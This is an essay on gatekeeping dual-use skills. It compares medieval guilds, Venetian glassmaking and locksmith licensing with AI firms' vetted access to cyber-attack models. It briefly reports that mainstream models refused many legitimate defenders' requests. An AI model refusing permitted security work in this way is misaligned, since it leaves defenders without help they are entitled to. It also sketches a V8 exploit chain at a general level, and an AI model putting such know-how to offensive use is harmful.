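# Guilds, licensing bodies and private gatekeepers of dual-use skills

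## What it means to control access to a dangerous skill

A dual-use skill serves honest work and serious crime equally well. A locksmith and a burglar open the same locks, and a quarry blaster knows much of what a bomber needs to know. Societies have tried many ways of deciding who may have such skills, including guild membership, licences, permits and export controls. AI companies now face the same decision. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reported that only a limited number of customers would get it at first. A day earlier, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* had described one automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and produced a repair for each, at a total cost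 of $1.2 million in model fees. Each flaw could let a user with limited rights on a machine gain greater control of it. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic block much of this work for ordinary customers and lift some of the blocks for people and organisations they have checked. The older cases bear directly on whether private firms should make that choice or a professional or public body should make it for them.

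### Why security work is dual-use

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that lets someone break the system's security rules. Such weaknesses include poor configuration and design decisions as well as programming mistakes, according to *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of these flaws. An exploit is a program or sequence of steps that uses a particular vulnerability.

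A flaw that OpenAI found in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, shows the difference between a vulnerability and an exploit. OpenAI explained in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that V8 skipped a safety check when it converted values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could come out as a very large number. This arithmetic error is the vulnerability, and it looks minor on its own. The exploit begins when an attacker uses the large number as a position in a list. V8 may wrongly treat that position as inside the list and skip its usual check, which lets the attacker read or overwrite memory outside the list. The attacker generally needs a second vulnerability to escape the area in which V8 contains such errors, and OpenAI's model found one of those too.

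Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Red teaming is a broader form in which the testers imitate a real adversary. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a manual for the US standards agency NIST, divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During discovery, the testers map the system and compare what they find with lists of known flaws. This identifies only possible vulnerabilities, and automated scanners raise many false alarms. The manual places executing an attack "at the heart of any penetration test" because a successful attack confirms that a vulnerability is real and shows the owner what an intruder could have reached.

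Much defensive security work does not require attacking software. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for its vetting scheme, says the company's ordinary models are sufficient for reviewing code and patching known issues. But an owner with hundreds of unconfirmed flaws and few engineers has to know which ones matter, and the best evidence is a working exploit, which will also work against anyone else running the same unpatched software.

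Permission separates a tester from an intruder. Scarfone and colleagues place management's documented approval in the planning phase, before any testing starts. No one can tell from the technique alone whether that approval exists, so a company that sells attack software or hosts a model also has to consider who is making the request. The result can greatly affect how much help that person gets. In OpenAI's own test, its standard GPT-5.6 Sol model completed 1.5% of a set of advanced attack requests, while the version for vetted customers completed 95.0%.

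*Blind Refusal* (2026), a paper on AI models that refuse to help people get round unjust rules, offers a usable test of dual-use knowledge: could someone take the dangerous part of a helpful answer and do harm with it in a completely different setting? Its categories put defeating locks and alarms alongside making explosives and exploiting software flaws, which is some reason to compare software exploits with the older trades in locks and explosives. They differ in scale, though, because a burglar with a pick opens one door at a time, while an exploit for a common operating system threatens every unpatched machine that runs it.

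### Knowledge, people, tools and materials

An access scheme is any arrangement for deciding who may learn a dangerous skill or hold its tools or materials. The person or body that runs it is the gatekeeper. Gatekeepers can restrict four things, which respond very differently to restriction.

Knowledge is the hardest to control, because the person who shares it still has it. Restricting it mostly delays its spread. Security researchers deliberately use this delay when they practice what CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* calls limited disclosure. They announce that a flaw exists but withhold the demonstration exploit and other technical details, hoping to slow attackers down until a fix is released.

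Trained people are fewer and easier to identify. A gatekeeper can limit who enters training, who may practise, and sometimes whom a practitioner may teach or work for. Physical tools are easier to control than software, because someone has to make each lock pick, while a program can be copied with almost no effort. In 2008, Scarfone and colleagues pointed readers to a public database of exploit code for many known flaws. Materials such as explosives are in some ways the easiest of the four to control, because they take up space and get used up, so buyers have to keep returning to a seller who can track how much they buy.

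For most of history, access to dangerous skills was controlled largely by limiting who could learn them. This worked because much of a skill can be what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people learn by practising beside an expert and which nobody can fully write down. A manual can explain how a lock works but can't teach the feel of a pin setting under the pick, so a stolen book does limited damage. When a skill is mostly tacit, learning it takes a long time and a willing teacher, and each teacher can take on only a few pupils. A trade can therefore restrict such a skill without any law by refusing to teach outsiders.

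Attacking computers was partly a skill of this kind. Scarfone and colleagues described penetration testing as labour-intensive and requiring great expertise. AI models weaken that protection because they can do much of what only a trained person could do before. In a commentary for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Elly Rostoum wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model can find in hours what took a skilled researcher months. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a mid-2026 paper from the British defence institute RUSI, was more cautious, arguing that the operator's skill and the software around the model remain crucial. Both views can be right. OpenAI's Linux run cost an average of under $1,300 per flaw, without a researcher working on each one, but it used a pipeline that OpenAI's own specialists had built. The expertise now goes into designing the system, and far fewer experts may be enough.

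Control over access also depends heavily on where the model runs. If it runs on the company's own computers, the company can refuse customers or cut them off. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, so it spreads the way knowledge does, and its maker can't choose or monitor its users.

### The five steps of an access scheme

An access scheme, from a medieval guild to an AI company's sign-up form, can involve five steps: choosing what to restrict, deciding who qualifies, checking applicants, monitoring how people use their access, and removing people or hearing their appeals. Some schemes do one step carefully and skip another.

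Controlling access to a dangerous skill means deciding which abilities to restrict from a range that is mostly harmless. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cyber defence, sets out three approaches for developers. They would promote access to less risky capabilities, and might even release models openly. For riskier capabilities, they would control who gets which one, and they would deny the most dangerous by default to all but a select few defenders. Such decisions need regular revision, because a capability that only one company has this year may be common the next.

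The second step is setting who qualifies, which depends on what the gatekeeper takes as a sign of trustworthiness. That sign could be competence, a clean record, a real need, membership of a recognised organisation or nationality. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for the most capable AI systems, would base access on legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. None of these criteria tests skill, which mattered a great deal to guilds.

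Vetting applicants is separate from setting the rule they have to meet. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, treats the criteria for a legitimate user and the methods of verifying one as different elements. The distinction is useful because a sensible rule does little good if applicants can meet it with a forged letter. Vendors can save on vetting by delegating it. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), which adapts banks' rules against money laundering to biological AI, would have research institutions vouch for their own people and be accountable for the vetting. This costs the vendor little but probably makes access harder for capable researchers who belong to no institution.

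Even perfect vetting describes an applicant only at the time of the check. People change, and accounts get stolen. *Know Your Scientist* therefore adds ongoing monitoring for activity that does not fit the user's declared purpose. Whether a gatekeeper can monitor use depends on what it restricts. A seller of lock picks cannot see what happens after the sale, but a company that hosts a model can record every request. The MAIAM proposal relies on this ability and calls for identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access, so that someone is accountable for each use.

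A gatekeeper's power is most visible when it removes someone's access, and appeals are the easiest part for a private scheme to leave out. Anthropic, for instance, reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. Reapplying gives the applicant another chance, but it does not send the first decision to anyone outside the company for review.

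### Three kinds of gatekeeper

A private vendor controls access because it owns the product and can refuse to sell it. A professional body, meaning an organisation of practitioners that sets entry standards, controls access through membership and can discipline or expel members. A public authority can legally punish even people who never applied to it. Vendors and professional bodies tend to have the expertise and public authorities the power to compel, which is why many real schemes combine them. Rostoum observed that Anthropic, by setting the terms on which others may use Mythos, was "behaving like a regulator". Governments can also override a vendor's decision, as the US Commerce Secretary did in June 2026 by ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models.

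The permissions that gatekeepers grant differ in what happens to a person who lacks them. A licence is legal permission to practise an occupation or carry out a transaction, and anyone who does so without one breaks the law. A permit is narrower, giving legal permission to buy, hold or use a particular material. Certification is proof of competence that others may rely on but the law does not require. Anthropic, for example, accepts the OSCP, a certificate in attacking computer systems, as part of the evidence when a company's in-house testers apply for fewer blocks. If enough gatekeepers ask for the same certificate, people who lack it may be shut out of the work even though no law forbids them to do it.

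### How to judge a scheme

Four questions apply to any access scheme: whether it reduces harm, whom it wrongly excludes, who profits from it, and who can overrule the gatekeeper.

Harm prevented is the hardest effect to establish, because a crime that never happened leaves no record. A count of refusals helps little, since turning a criminal away prevents nothing if the criminal has a substitute, such as a rival supplier or an open-weight model with the same capability. Rostoum claims that every major offensive capability has gone from early containment to gradual diffusion and then to general availability. The commentary names no cases to support so broad a claim, but OpenAI assumes much the same about AI in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which describes a limited period in which to strengthen protections before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. If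 that is right, the fair way to judge a restriction on AI is by how long it delayed wide availability and how many flaws defenders repaired in that time.

The people a scheme wrongly excludes are often the ones it was meant to help. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, points out that the capabilities that justify restriction are also the ones that allied defenders need. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that leading companies' models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. Even a fairly good check can exclude many honest people if criminals are rare among applicants. Suppose that one applicant in a thousand is a criminal, and that the vetting catches nine criminals in ten but wrongly refuses one honest applicant in twenty. For every thousand applicants, the gatekeeper would turn away about fifty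 honest people to stop at most one criminal. That may be worthwhile if the criminal would have shut down a hospital, but not if the criminal could have found the same capability elsewhere and the fifty were looking after the hospital's computers.

Asking who profited matters because a restriction on supply is worth money to those still allowed to sell the skill. Capture means bending a rule or regulator to serve the trade it is meant to restrain. A safety rule can easily disguise capture, since the same entry requirement can keep out both incompetent practitioners and capable competitors. Profit alone does not prove capture, because a sound rule may also enrich the people who satisfy it. RUSI also worries about governments putting pressure on companies. It argues that without shared standards, each AI company has to bargain with governments alone, which makes it easier for a government to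 shape what the company sells and to whom.

RUSI asks who sets the AI companies' tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded people have. Recourse differs sharply between kinds of gatekeeper. A customer refused by one vendor can try any other that sells the same thing, but usually has nobody above the vendor to complain to. Someone refused by a public authority has nowhere else to apply, though in many countries a court will hear the complaint. Professional bodies often have their own appeal panels, made up of fellow practitioners who may be the applicant's future competitors.

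## How craft guilds kept skills among their members

Before modern licensing, European craftsmen controlled access to their skills mainly through guilds. In *The Economics of Guilds* (2014), the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie defines a guild as an association of people who share certain characteristics and pursue common purposes. The great majority of guilds formed around an occupation. A craft guild resembled a modern professional body, except that in most towns anyone who wanted to practise the trade had to belong. Ogilvie's later book, *The European Guilds* (2019), is a long and highly critical study based on 17,384 observations of guilds in 23 European societies over nine centuries. Ogilvie's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds* summarises its findings.

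### From apprentice to master

A boy normally entered a craft as an apprentice, working under one master for a fixed number of years. Many guilds limited how many apprentices a master could take, which limited how many people could learn the craft. Around 1268 Étienne Boileau, the king's provost in Paris, had the city's trades record their rules in the *Livre des métiers*, or Book of Trades. The goldsmiths' rules, in Boileau's *Statut des orfèvres*, allowed each master one apprentice from outside the family but any number from his own kin or his wife's.

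After the apprenticeship, a trained worker spent years as a journeyman, earning wages from a master. Francesca Trivellato, in a chapter on Venice in Epstein and Prak's *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (2008), reports that the city's silk weavers required five years at each stage until 1673. They then raised the apprenticeship to seven years and the journeyman stage to six, so a newcomer needed thirteen years to become a master. The weavers justified the change by citing foreign competition.

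Entrants commonly swore to obey the guild's rules, and in some trades to keep its methods secret. The last requirement was often a masterpiece, a test piece that the masters judged. The masters had a reason to be strict, since every candidate who passed became a competitor. They were less strict with their own families. Venetian guilds let masters' sons join without a test if they paid a tax.

Guilds continued to supervise masters after admitting them. The Venetian silk weavers' statutes fixed the width, length, weight and thread count of each kind of cloth, and a special committee inspected the finished pieces. From 1494 merchants also had to register every fabric with the guild and have it officially stamped. The inspectors had little interest in how a master worked, and Italian guild statutes seldom regulated production methods in detail.

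Punishment began with fines. Many guilds opened their assemblies by reading the regulations aloud, then dealt with offences. Expulsion was much more serious where membership was compulsory, because it took away a master's legal right to earn a living from the trade. According to Ogilvie, guilds also hired spies, brought lawsuits and sometimes acted without legal authority against non-members who practised the trade. They never stopped such work completely. Outsiders sold illegally to customers who wanted lower prices, and some members quietly undercut their colleagues.

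### Who could not join

Almost all guilds excluded women, Jews, Muslims and Roma, and they commonly discriminated against people born elsewhere. Guilds in Catholic and Protestant towns also kept out Christians of the other denomination. Some German guilds demanded proof of eight legitimately born great-grandparents. Entry fees, which averaged more than a year's income, excluded many of the rest.

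Ogilvie makes a good case that guilds did more than follow the widespread prejudice of their time. Guilds forbade their members to employ women and Jews, and forbade customers to buy from either group. These rules would have been pointless if masters and customers had not wanted to hire and buy from them. On this account, guilds used prejudice to protect their members from competition, and enforced it on people who would otherwise have followed their own financial interest.

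Widows were the main exception to the rule against women. More than 99 per cent of guilds between about 1200 and 1860 were all-male but let a master's widow carry on the workshop, usually on worse terms than a man's. She might have to pay extra fees, have a son or stay unmarried. By Ogilvie's count, widows headed 18 per cent of town households but ran only 8 per cent of the workshops in guilded trades. Age and poverty could explain part of that gap, but the guilds' conditions must have made it harder for widows to stay in business.

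People excluded from a guild could sometimes still learn its skill. When a 1754 reform admitted women to the Venetian silk weavers' guild, Trivellato reports, 1,128 women who had never enrolled were already weaving, along with 344 wives, daughters and widows of masters. Together they made up 65 per cent of the guild's workers. Twenty years later women still ran only a tenth of the workshops. The guild had kept most women from weaving on their own account but not from learning to weave, and that kind of control is of little use against a skill that is dangerous in itself.

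### Locks, blades and guns

Locksmiths had an obvious reason to worry about misuse, and the Paris locksmiths entered their own statutes in the *Livre des métiers*. Writers on the trade often say those statutes allowed a locksmith to make a key only with the lock in front of him. If so, the rule let locksmiths screen customers without judging their character, because the person who can produce a lock is usually its owner. A servant who had secretly pressed the master's key into wax could not have had a copy made from the impression alone. The rule would not have stopped a thief who carried off a whole locked chest, since he could have brought the lock with him.

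The trades largely drafted these statutes themselves, but royal power backed them. Bourlet explains in *Le Livre des métiers dit d'Étienne Boileau* that the provost held the king's authority to regulate economic life.

Masters of the craft also passed on their knowledge secretly and by word of mouth from the thirteenth century, according to Architectura's *Les livres d'architecture*, a guide to early technical books. Mathurin Jousse, a French locksmith who published a book on the subject in the seventeenth century, complained that the best practitioners had been content to earn their money and had died without sharing their discoveries. This secrecy may have kept some burglars ignorant, but by Jousse's account the craft also lost much of its knowledge this way.

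*Transmission of Useful Knowledge in Texts Written by Craftsmen* points out that craftsmen could have written more by the late Middle Ages but had little need to, because masters taught apprentices directly. The same study also describes deliberate secrecy in Solingen, a German town famous for its blades. Bladesmiths, hardeners and grinders there had to swear not to disclose how they made the blades, but the craftsmen who assembled the finished swords were exempt. The oath was probably meant to protect the town's method of making good steel blades. If it had been meant to keep weapons from dangerous people, it would hardly have exempted the workers who completed the swords.

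Gunnery was the most dangerous skill of the period, but its practitioners wrote it down. The *Feuerwerkbuch*, or Firework Book, was an early fifteenth-century German manual on making saltpetre, gunpowder and incendiary devices. It opens by explaining why princes, knights and other lords need good master gunners, and how much those gunners must know. Most young gunsmiths could read and write, and *Gunpowder*, a history of the technology, describes them copying out their master's version, adding to it and rearranging it. Müller (2019) edited and translated one such copy in *The Firework Book* as an example of both tradition and change in the craft.

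Masters who owned manuscripts and lords who paid for guns therefore controlled access to this knowledge. Even if a gunner promised his employer secrecy, he could take the recipes with him when he left. A copy did not replace a gunner's training, since a reader still had to find saltpetre, purify it and survive the first attempts. But each new copy made the next one easier to obtain, and no master could recall the copies already made.

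### Venetian glass and the workers who left

Venice tried to keep its skilled people as well as their secrets. In 1291 the government ordered all glass furnaces to move to the nearby island of Murano, to reduce the risk of fire in the city. Concentrating the industry on one island also made it easier to watch. Trivellato writes that the republic treated Murano's glassmaking methods as a state affair and severely punished people who took the skills or raw materials abroad. The glassblowers' guild also had an interest in keeping both at home. Britain later tried similar bans to stop its artisans from emigrating.

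Glassmakers still left Murano, at first for short stays in nearby places, often during the annual break when the furnaces were cold, according to *Vetrai muranesi in Fiandra e in Inghilterra nel Cinquecento*, a study of Murano glassmakers in Flanders and England. Foreign recruiters became keener around the middle of the fifteenth century, when Murano began to produce *cristallo*, an unusually clear and colourless glass. The Courtauld's *From Venice to London* reports that the emigrants first settled in Antwerp. Museo Correr, one of Venice's civic museums, records that emigration later increased despite the laws. By then, according to Hyatt's *Sì in Muran come fuora de Muran*, workshops from London to Dubrovnik were making glass in the Venetian style.

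The share of the workforce that left is hard to estimate. Historians have matched the names of emigrants in foreign records against the Venetian archives, but these matches do not show how many others left. The glass itself is better evidence that enough people left to matter.

Glassmakers plainly kept leaving, even if the republic occasionally had runaways killed. *Island of Glass* repeats the popular story that those who left without permission risked death at the hands of professional assassins. Hyatt summarises recent research as finding a culture of semi-open secretiveness on Murano, which fits the record of constant movement better. From 1660, Venice also required the merchants who financed production to pay an annual subsidy to unemployed master glassblowers, which presumably made foreign offers less tempting.

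Venice led European glassmaking from the fifteenth century to the late seventeenth even though its bans often failed, so something else must have protected its lead. Raw materials were partly responsible. A recruiter who hired a Murano master also needed the right ashes and stones, and the best ashes came from Syria and Egypt. Tacit knowledge also mattered. McCray (1996), in *The Culture and Technology of Glass in Renaissance Venice*, examined surviving pieces and concluded that the quality of the material could not fully explain the glass's success. Much of the credit belonged to the workers' skill in shaping it.

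A Murano glassblower's skills were tied to the glass he worked with. McCray modelled how the viscosity of different glasses changes with temperature and found that *cristallo* stayed soft over a wide range, which gave a glassblower time for elaborate work. By the same rough measure, a seventeenth-century Bohemian glass stiffened almost twice as sharply as *cristallo* when it cooled. A Murano master working with it would have had to change habits that had taken years to learn.

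Rivals eventually developed alternatives to the Venetian methods, which the emigration laws could not restrict. Louis XIV's minister Colbert recruited Murano workers to Paris in 1665–66 to make mirrors, but Trivellato places the turning point in 1688, when a new French process came into use. Workers poured molten glass onto a large surface and polished it, which made bigger mirrors in half the time and replaced skilled artisans with unskilled ones. An English patent had covered a clear glass made with lead in 1676, and Bohemian makers produced theirs with potash. Both glasses competed with *cristallo* in quality and used cheaper materials.

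Secrets also spread within Murano. The furnaces stood along a single street, and most producers learned to make *cristallo* within a few decades of its invention. Trivellato draws here on Pamela Long, a historian of technology whose *Openness, Secrecy, Authorship* (2001) deals with craft secrecy. Long notes that the state protected glassmaking knowledge from outsiders as communal property, while individual glassmakers competed with one another and guarded their own recipe books. Families included these books in dowries, and rivals sometimes stole them. A "secret" could thus be known to hundreds of people on the island or kept within one family.

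### Nuremberg's crafts under the council

Nuremberg, a self-governing city in southern Germany, put its crafts under public control. Craftsmen and merchants supported a revolt against the city council in 1348–49, for reasons that Historisches Lexikon Bayerns' *Nuremberg, Imperial City* describes as mainly political. After the revolt failed, the authorities permanently banned craftsmen from organising themselves, and council members ran each craft's affairs. From 1370, eight representatives of the leading crafts sat on the inner council, but the 26 burgomasters outnumbered them.

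Craft life in Nuremberg survived the ban. Individual trades kept their confraternities and customs, and Nuremberg Municipal Museums' *Ancient Crafts* dates the end of the old organisations to 1868. The city's brassware sold as far away as Africa, South America and India, according to the guide to the Fembohaus, the city museum, so a highly skilled export industry evidently did not need a self-governing guild.

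Nuremberg's council was not a neutral regulator. It had taken power over the crafts because organised craftsmen had threatened its rule, and a small group of patrician families came to dominate it. Accounts of the city also describe "locked" trades, whose workers the council would not allow to leave. If that is right, the council used much the same method as Venice to keep a valuable industry at home. A craftsman with a grievance against a guild could at least hope for help from the town government, but in Nuremberg the town government was itself the gatekeeper.

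In Venice, the guilds ran their own affairs under a powerful Senate. Outsiders could turn to it for help against a guild, but insiders could also lobby it. In 1688–89 the Senate allowed fifty women to work at silk looms against the wishes of the weavers' guild. When a Florentine dyer received a patent for a new black dye in 1712, the dyers supported him but the silk merchants objected, and the Senate eventually cut back his privileges.

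### Carriers of skill or cartels

Historians disagree sharply about what guild control achieved. Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argues that guilds emerged to provide transferable skills through apprenticeship. A master spends time and materials on a beginner who produces little at first, and doesn't recover them if the apprentice leaves as soon as he becomes useful. If nobody can set up in the trade without finishing an apprenticeship, the apprentice has a reason to stay. Epstein adds that migrating workers carried techniques from town to town, and that guilds gave inventors a temporary monopoly on their ideas. *S. R. Epstein (1960-2007) and the Guilds*, an essay on this work, records his overall view that guilds benefited Europe's economies.

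Tacit knowledge is central to the case. A later paper, Epstein (2006), opens with a remark by the French official Trudaine de Montigny, who wrote in 1762 that crafts would never pass from one nation to another in writing, because people can learn them only by watching and practising. If he was right, some institution had to get beginners into workshops and keep them there.

Ogilvie doubts that guilds were needed to train apprentices, support travelling workers or reward inventors. Sixty per cent of Italian guilds had no training requirements, and apprenticeships outside guilds were common where guilds did not ban them. Between a third and a half of guild apprentices dropped out, which weakens the argument that guilds kept masters and apprentices to their contracts. Workers also travelled without guilds. Europe had about 300,000 migrant workers around 1750, and only a minority were guild journeymen.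 Guild monopolies were poorly suited to rewarding inventors, because they were permanent and benefited every master, including those who had never invented anything. Ogilvie concedes that some guild training was probably useful to those who received it, but thinks the harm to those shut out was greater.

Ogilvie accused Epstein of errors and distortions about her German evidence in a published reply, which the forum post *The trouble with guilds* quotes. He had cited spinners as women who could work in guilded crafts without belonging to a master's family. She answered that guilds confined such women to spinning, capped their wages and prosecuted those who tried anything else. Her reply seems to me to settle this point only for the German trades she studied, though the Venetian silk weavers look broadly similar.

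*The European Guilds* draws on two databases that Ogilvie built from 1,032 books, articles and documents, one with 12,051 descriptive observations and the other with 5,333 measurements. Each observation records a guild, or a group of guilds, doing a particular thing at a particular time. The databases are much better evidence than single cases, since a historian can find a guild to fit almost any theory. But they are not a random sample, as Ogilvie acknowledges. They depend on what record-keepers wrote down, what survived and what later historians chose to study, and a guild that quietly trained good craftsmen may have left fewer traces than one that went to court.

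Her comparison of whole economies is weaker evidence. Guilds were weakest in Holland, England and Flanders, which grew fastest, and strongest in Germany, Spain and Sweden, which stagnated. She acknowledges that this association does not prove causation, and EH.net's review of *The European Guilds* calls the analysis brief and highly aggregated. It also notes that the state or town magistrates limited guild power more consistently in the countries with weak guilds than elsewhere.

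Some historians avoid a single verdict on guilds. Trivellato asks why particular guilds accepted some innovations and refused others. She finds that Murano's masters welcomed horse-driven stone-grinding mills, which replaced unskilled labourers, but kept out imported French mirrors. *Apprenticeship, Flexibility, and Rigidity* argues that the supposed opposition between craft and innovation is probably a nineteenth-century invention.

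Epstein's and Ogilvie's accounts of guilds are closer than they look on the points that matter for controlling dangerous skills. Epstein, the guilds' best-known defender, praises them for spreading techniques across Europe and does not credit them with keeping knowledge in. Ogilvie shows that they could keep people out of a legal market. The Venetian evidence suggests that guilds often did this while failing to stop their knowledge from spreading.

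### Public danger and income

Some rules did address danger. The clearest case is the rule that moved the glass furnaces to Murano, but the government made it, and it restricted where glassmakers worked, not who could become one. The locksmiths' rule about keys, if writers on the trade report it correctly, dealt directly with crime. Quality inspection protected buyers from bad cloth and false gold, though it also protected the guild's reputation and prices.

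The guilds' restrictions had far more to do with protecting members' income than with danger. Between 1672 and 1675 the Venetian guilds that finished beads and mirrors banned all new apprentices for ten years, and the Murano glassblowers closed their ranks from 1685 to 1690. Foreign competition had become much stronger, while mirrors were no more dangerous than before. According to Ogilvie, members spent most of their time at guild assemblies on defending the guild's privileges, and above all on planning lobbying and lawsuits.

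Apprenticeship may still have protected the public, though it wasn't designed to. A master who worked beside a boy for seven years probably learned more about his honesty than any modern background check would reveal, and a locksmith had good reason not to train a thief. Yet guilds made the fewest demands on masters' own sons, who could misuse a skill as easily as a stranger.

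## How locksmiths' skills and tools are restricted

Guild masters judged future members mainly by training, family and money. Governments that license locksmiths today start with the applicant's criminal record, which is a more direct sign of whether someone will misuse the skill. But most American states and all of Britain let anyone work as a locksmith. They rely on other controls, such as limits on who may receive lockpicks by post and penalties for carrying them with criminal intent.

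### A locksmith's licence in California

California licenses locksmiths through the Bureau of Security and Investigative Services, which also oversees private investigators, alarm companies and repossession agencies. The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* list only two general requirements for a locksmith company. It must undergo a criminal history review by the state Department of Justice and the FBI, and it must name the person who will run the business day to day. There is no exam or minimum training period. A shop that only duplicates keys needs no licence.

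A provision in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) requires individual applicants, business partners and designated company officers to each submit a recent photograph and two sets of fingerprints, one of which goes to the FBI. Fingerprints can reveal a criminal record that a false name would hide.

A conviction does not always disqualify an applicant. Under LegalFina's *Section § 6980.71*, an annotated copy of the statute, the state may refuse a licence over a crime, a serious act of dishonesty, a lie on the application or the loss of an earlier licence. The crime or act must be "substantially related" to a locksmith's work, and the bureau's chief must consider how serious it was, how long ago it happened and what the applicant has done since. The bureau can't refuse someone who has a certificate of rehabilitation solely for a felony.

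The bureau must give its reasons for a refusal in writing, and the applicant then has 30 days to request a formal hearing. If the refusal stands, the applicant can apply again after a year. Anthropic's applicants can reapply after only seven days but get no hearing.

Since 1 October 2025, an applicant has paid $275 to apply and $275 for the licence, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Renewal costs $550 every two years. All three fees are the highest the statute allows. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the bureau said it was heading for insolvency, partly because of the legal and hearing costs of disciplinary cases. Without more money, it might have had to process applications more slowly and cut back its investigations. Honest locksmiths therefore pay much of the cost of disciplinary cases through their fees,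 and a regulator short of money has a reason to bring fewer of those cases.

Employees can start work before anyone has checked them. According to LegalFina's *Section § 6980.42*, a new employee has seven days to submit an application and fingerprints, and someone who leaves within that time doesn't have to apply. The employee can then work on a temporary card for up to 120 days. People with convictions must wait for full registration, but in the first week that rule presumably depends on them disclosing their convictions to the employer.

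California also requires a locksmith who opens a home or business to record the name, address, telephone number, date of birth and identification number of the person who asked for entry. The locksmith must keep the form for two years and, according to Justia's copy of the rule, let any police officer inspect it. Unlike the medieval Paris rule on keys, which reportedly made customers produce the lock, California's rule makes them identify themselves. This does not prove that they live in the house, but it helps the police trace them if they don't.

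Once someone discovers that a locksmith has knowingly used professional skills or tools for a crime, or let someone else do so, the bureau can suspend or revoke the licence without waiting for a conviction. If a court convicts the locksmith of a related crime, the licence is automatically suspended once the bureau posts a notice.

### Other states and Britain

ALOA, the main American locksmiths' association, counted 13 states that license locksmiths in January 2025. Seven are Southern, from Maryland to Texas, and the others are California, Oregon, Nevada, Illinois, Connecticut and New Jersey. The total has grown since *Locksmiths* (Duffy, 2007), a report for Connecticut's legislature, found eight states that regulated the trade. In Nevada, one of the eight, county sheriffs issued permits, and state law gave them no criteria. Illinois's licensing law is due to expire in 2029 unless the legislature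 extends it.

The states that license locksmiths have very different requirements. *Locksmith Licensing*, from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, compared the 12 such states it counted in 2022. New Jersey's requirements took 1,095 days to meet, while those of nine states took none. Eight states required an exam. Fees ranged from $58 in Texas to $550 in Illinois. The danger from burglars is presumably similar in all 12 states, so it is hard to see how that alone could justify three years' preparation in New Jersey and none in California.

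In Texas, the state police regulate locksmiths. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Private Security* (2020) describes fingerprint checks, investigations of complaints and criminal prosecution of people who work without a licence.

A software company, Keys Inc., has proposed a single national licence. Locksmith Ledger's *The Future of Locksmith Licensing* reported that opponents think state rules are sufficient and worry about enforcement, higher costs and government overreach that would hurt small firms.

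Britain licenses door staff but not locksmiths. The Master Locksmiths Association's *Are locksmiths licensed in the UK?* estimates that about 6,500 unlicensed locksmiths are trading, compared with just over 340 that it has approved. To gain approval, a company must pass vetting, accept regular inspections and employ someone who has passed the association's exam. The association has an obvious interest in making the rest of the trade look risky, but its approval still seems to cover only about one locksmith in twenty.

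Unusually for a private body, the association can look further into applicants' past convictions than an ordinary employer can. British law lets people keep quiet about many convictions once enough time has passed, but Parliament changed the rules in 2009 so that the association could ask its applicants about them. It can't make anyone apply, however, and a locksmith with something to hide can trade without joining.

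British complaints about locksmiths mostly concern money. *Which? warns of locksmith 'bait-and-switch' traps* (Cavaglieri, December 2026) describes firms that pay to appear at the top of search results, quote a low price and then charge far more. *Locksmith scams*, an earlier guide from Which?, the consumer organisation, also describes poor workmanship and intimidation. None of these practices requires skill at opening locks, and a criminal record check would stop these firms only if the people who run them already had convictions.

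### Who may receive or carry lockpicks

The federal government does not license locksmiths, but since 1988 it has restricted who can receive their tools by mail. The statute, 39 U.S.C. § 3002a (GovInfo, *Title 39—Postal Service*), covers tools that move a lock's tumblers into the open position, bypass a lock without authority, or take an impression of a key. The Postal Service may deliver them only to a lock manufacturer or distributor, a "bona fide locksmith", a "bona fide repossessor", or a vehicle manufacturer or dealer. Its current rules, USPS's *452 Motor Vehicle Master Keys and Locksmithing Devices*, add car repair businesses. Under these rules, government agencies may receive master keys for vehicles but are not listed as recipients of lockpicks.

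The section never defines a bona fide locksmith. In California a sender could ask for a licence number, but the 37 states without licensing have no official register to check. The rule also does not cover private parcel companies, so a buyer who is not on the list can easily have picks delivered by one of them instead. The rule probably inconveniences hobbyists and security researchers more than burglars, who can also force a window instead of using picks.

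California lets anyone buy lockpicks but requires a record of the sale. *Penal Code section 466.1*, as published by Public.Law, requires the seller to take the buyer's name, address, date of birth and any identification number, get a signature and keep the receipt for a year in case the police want it. The rule also covers gifts. It cannot stop a first crime, but a buyer who plans one has to put their name on record or find a seller who will break the law.

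Whether it is a crime to possess a tool generally depends on what the owner intends to do with it. The Ohio Revised Code section *Possessing criminal tools* makes it a crime to have any article "with purpose to use it criminally", whether a crowbar or a lockpick. Because prosecutors can rarely prove purpose directly, the law allows them to rely on certain facts instead. Possessing a device made or adapted for criminal use is prima facie evidence of criminal purpose, which is enough to support the charge unless other evidence rebuts it. Possessing an article that criminals often use has the same effect only if the circumstances are suspicious.

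Virginia's law is harsher. Code of Virginia's *Possession of burglarious tools, etc* makes it a felony to have tools with intent to commit burglary, robbery or larceny. Possessing such tools is prima facie evidence of that intent for anyone except a licensed dealer. A licence therefore permits the holder to trade and also spares them from having to explain an innocent purpose.

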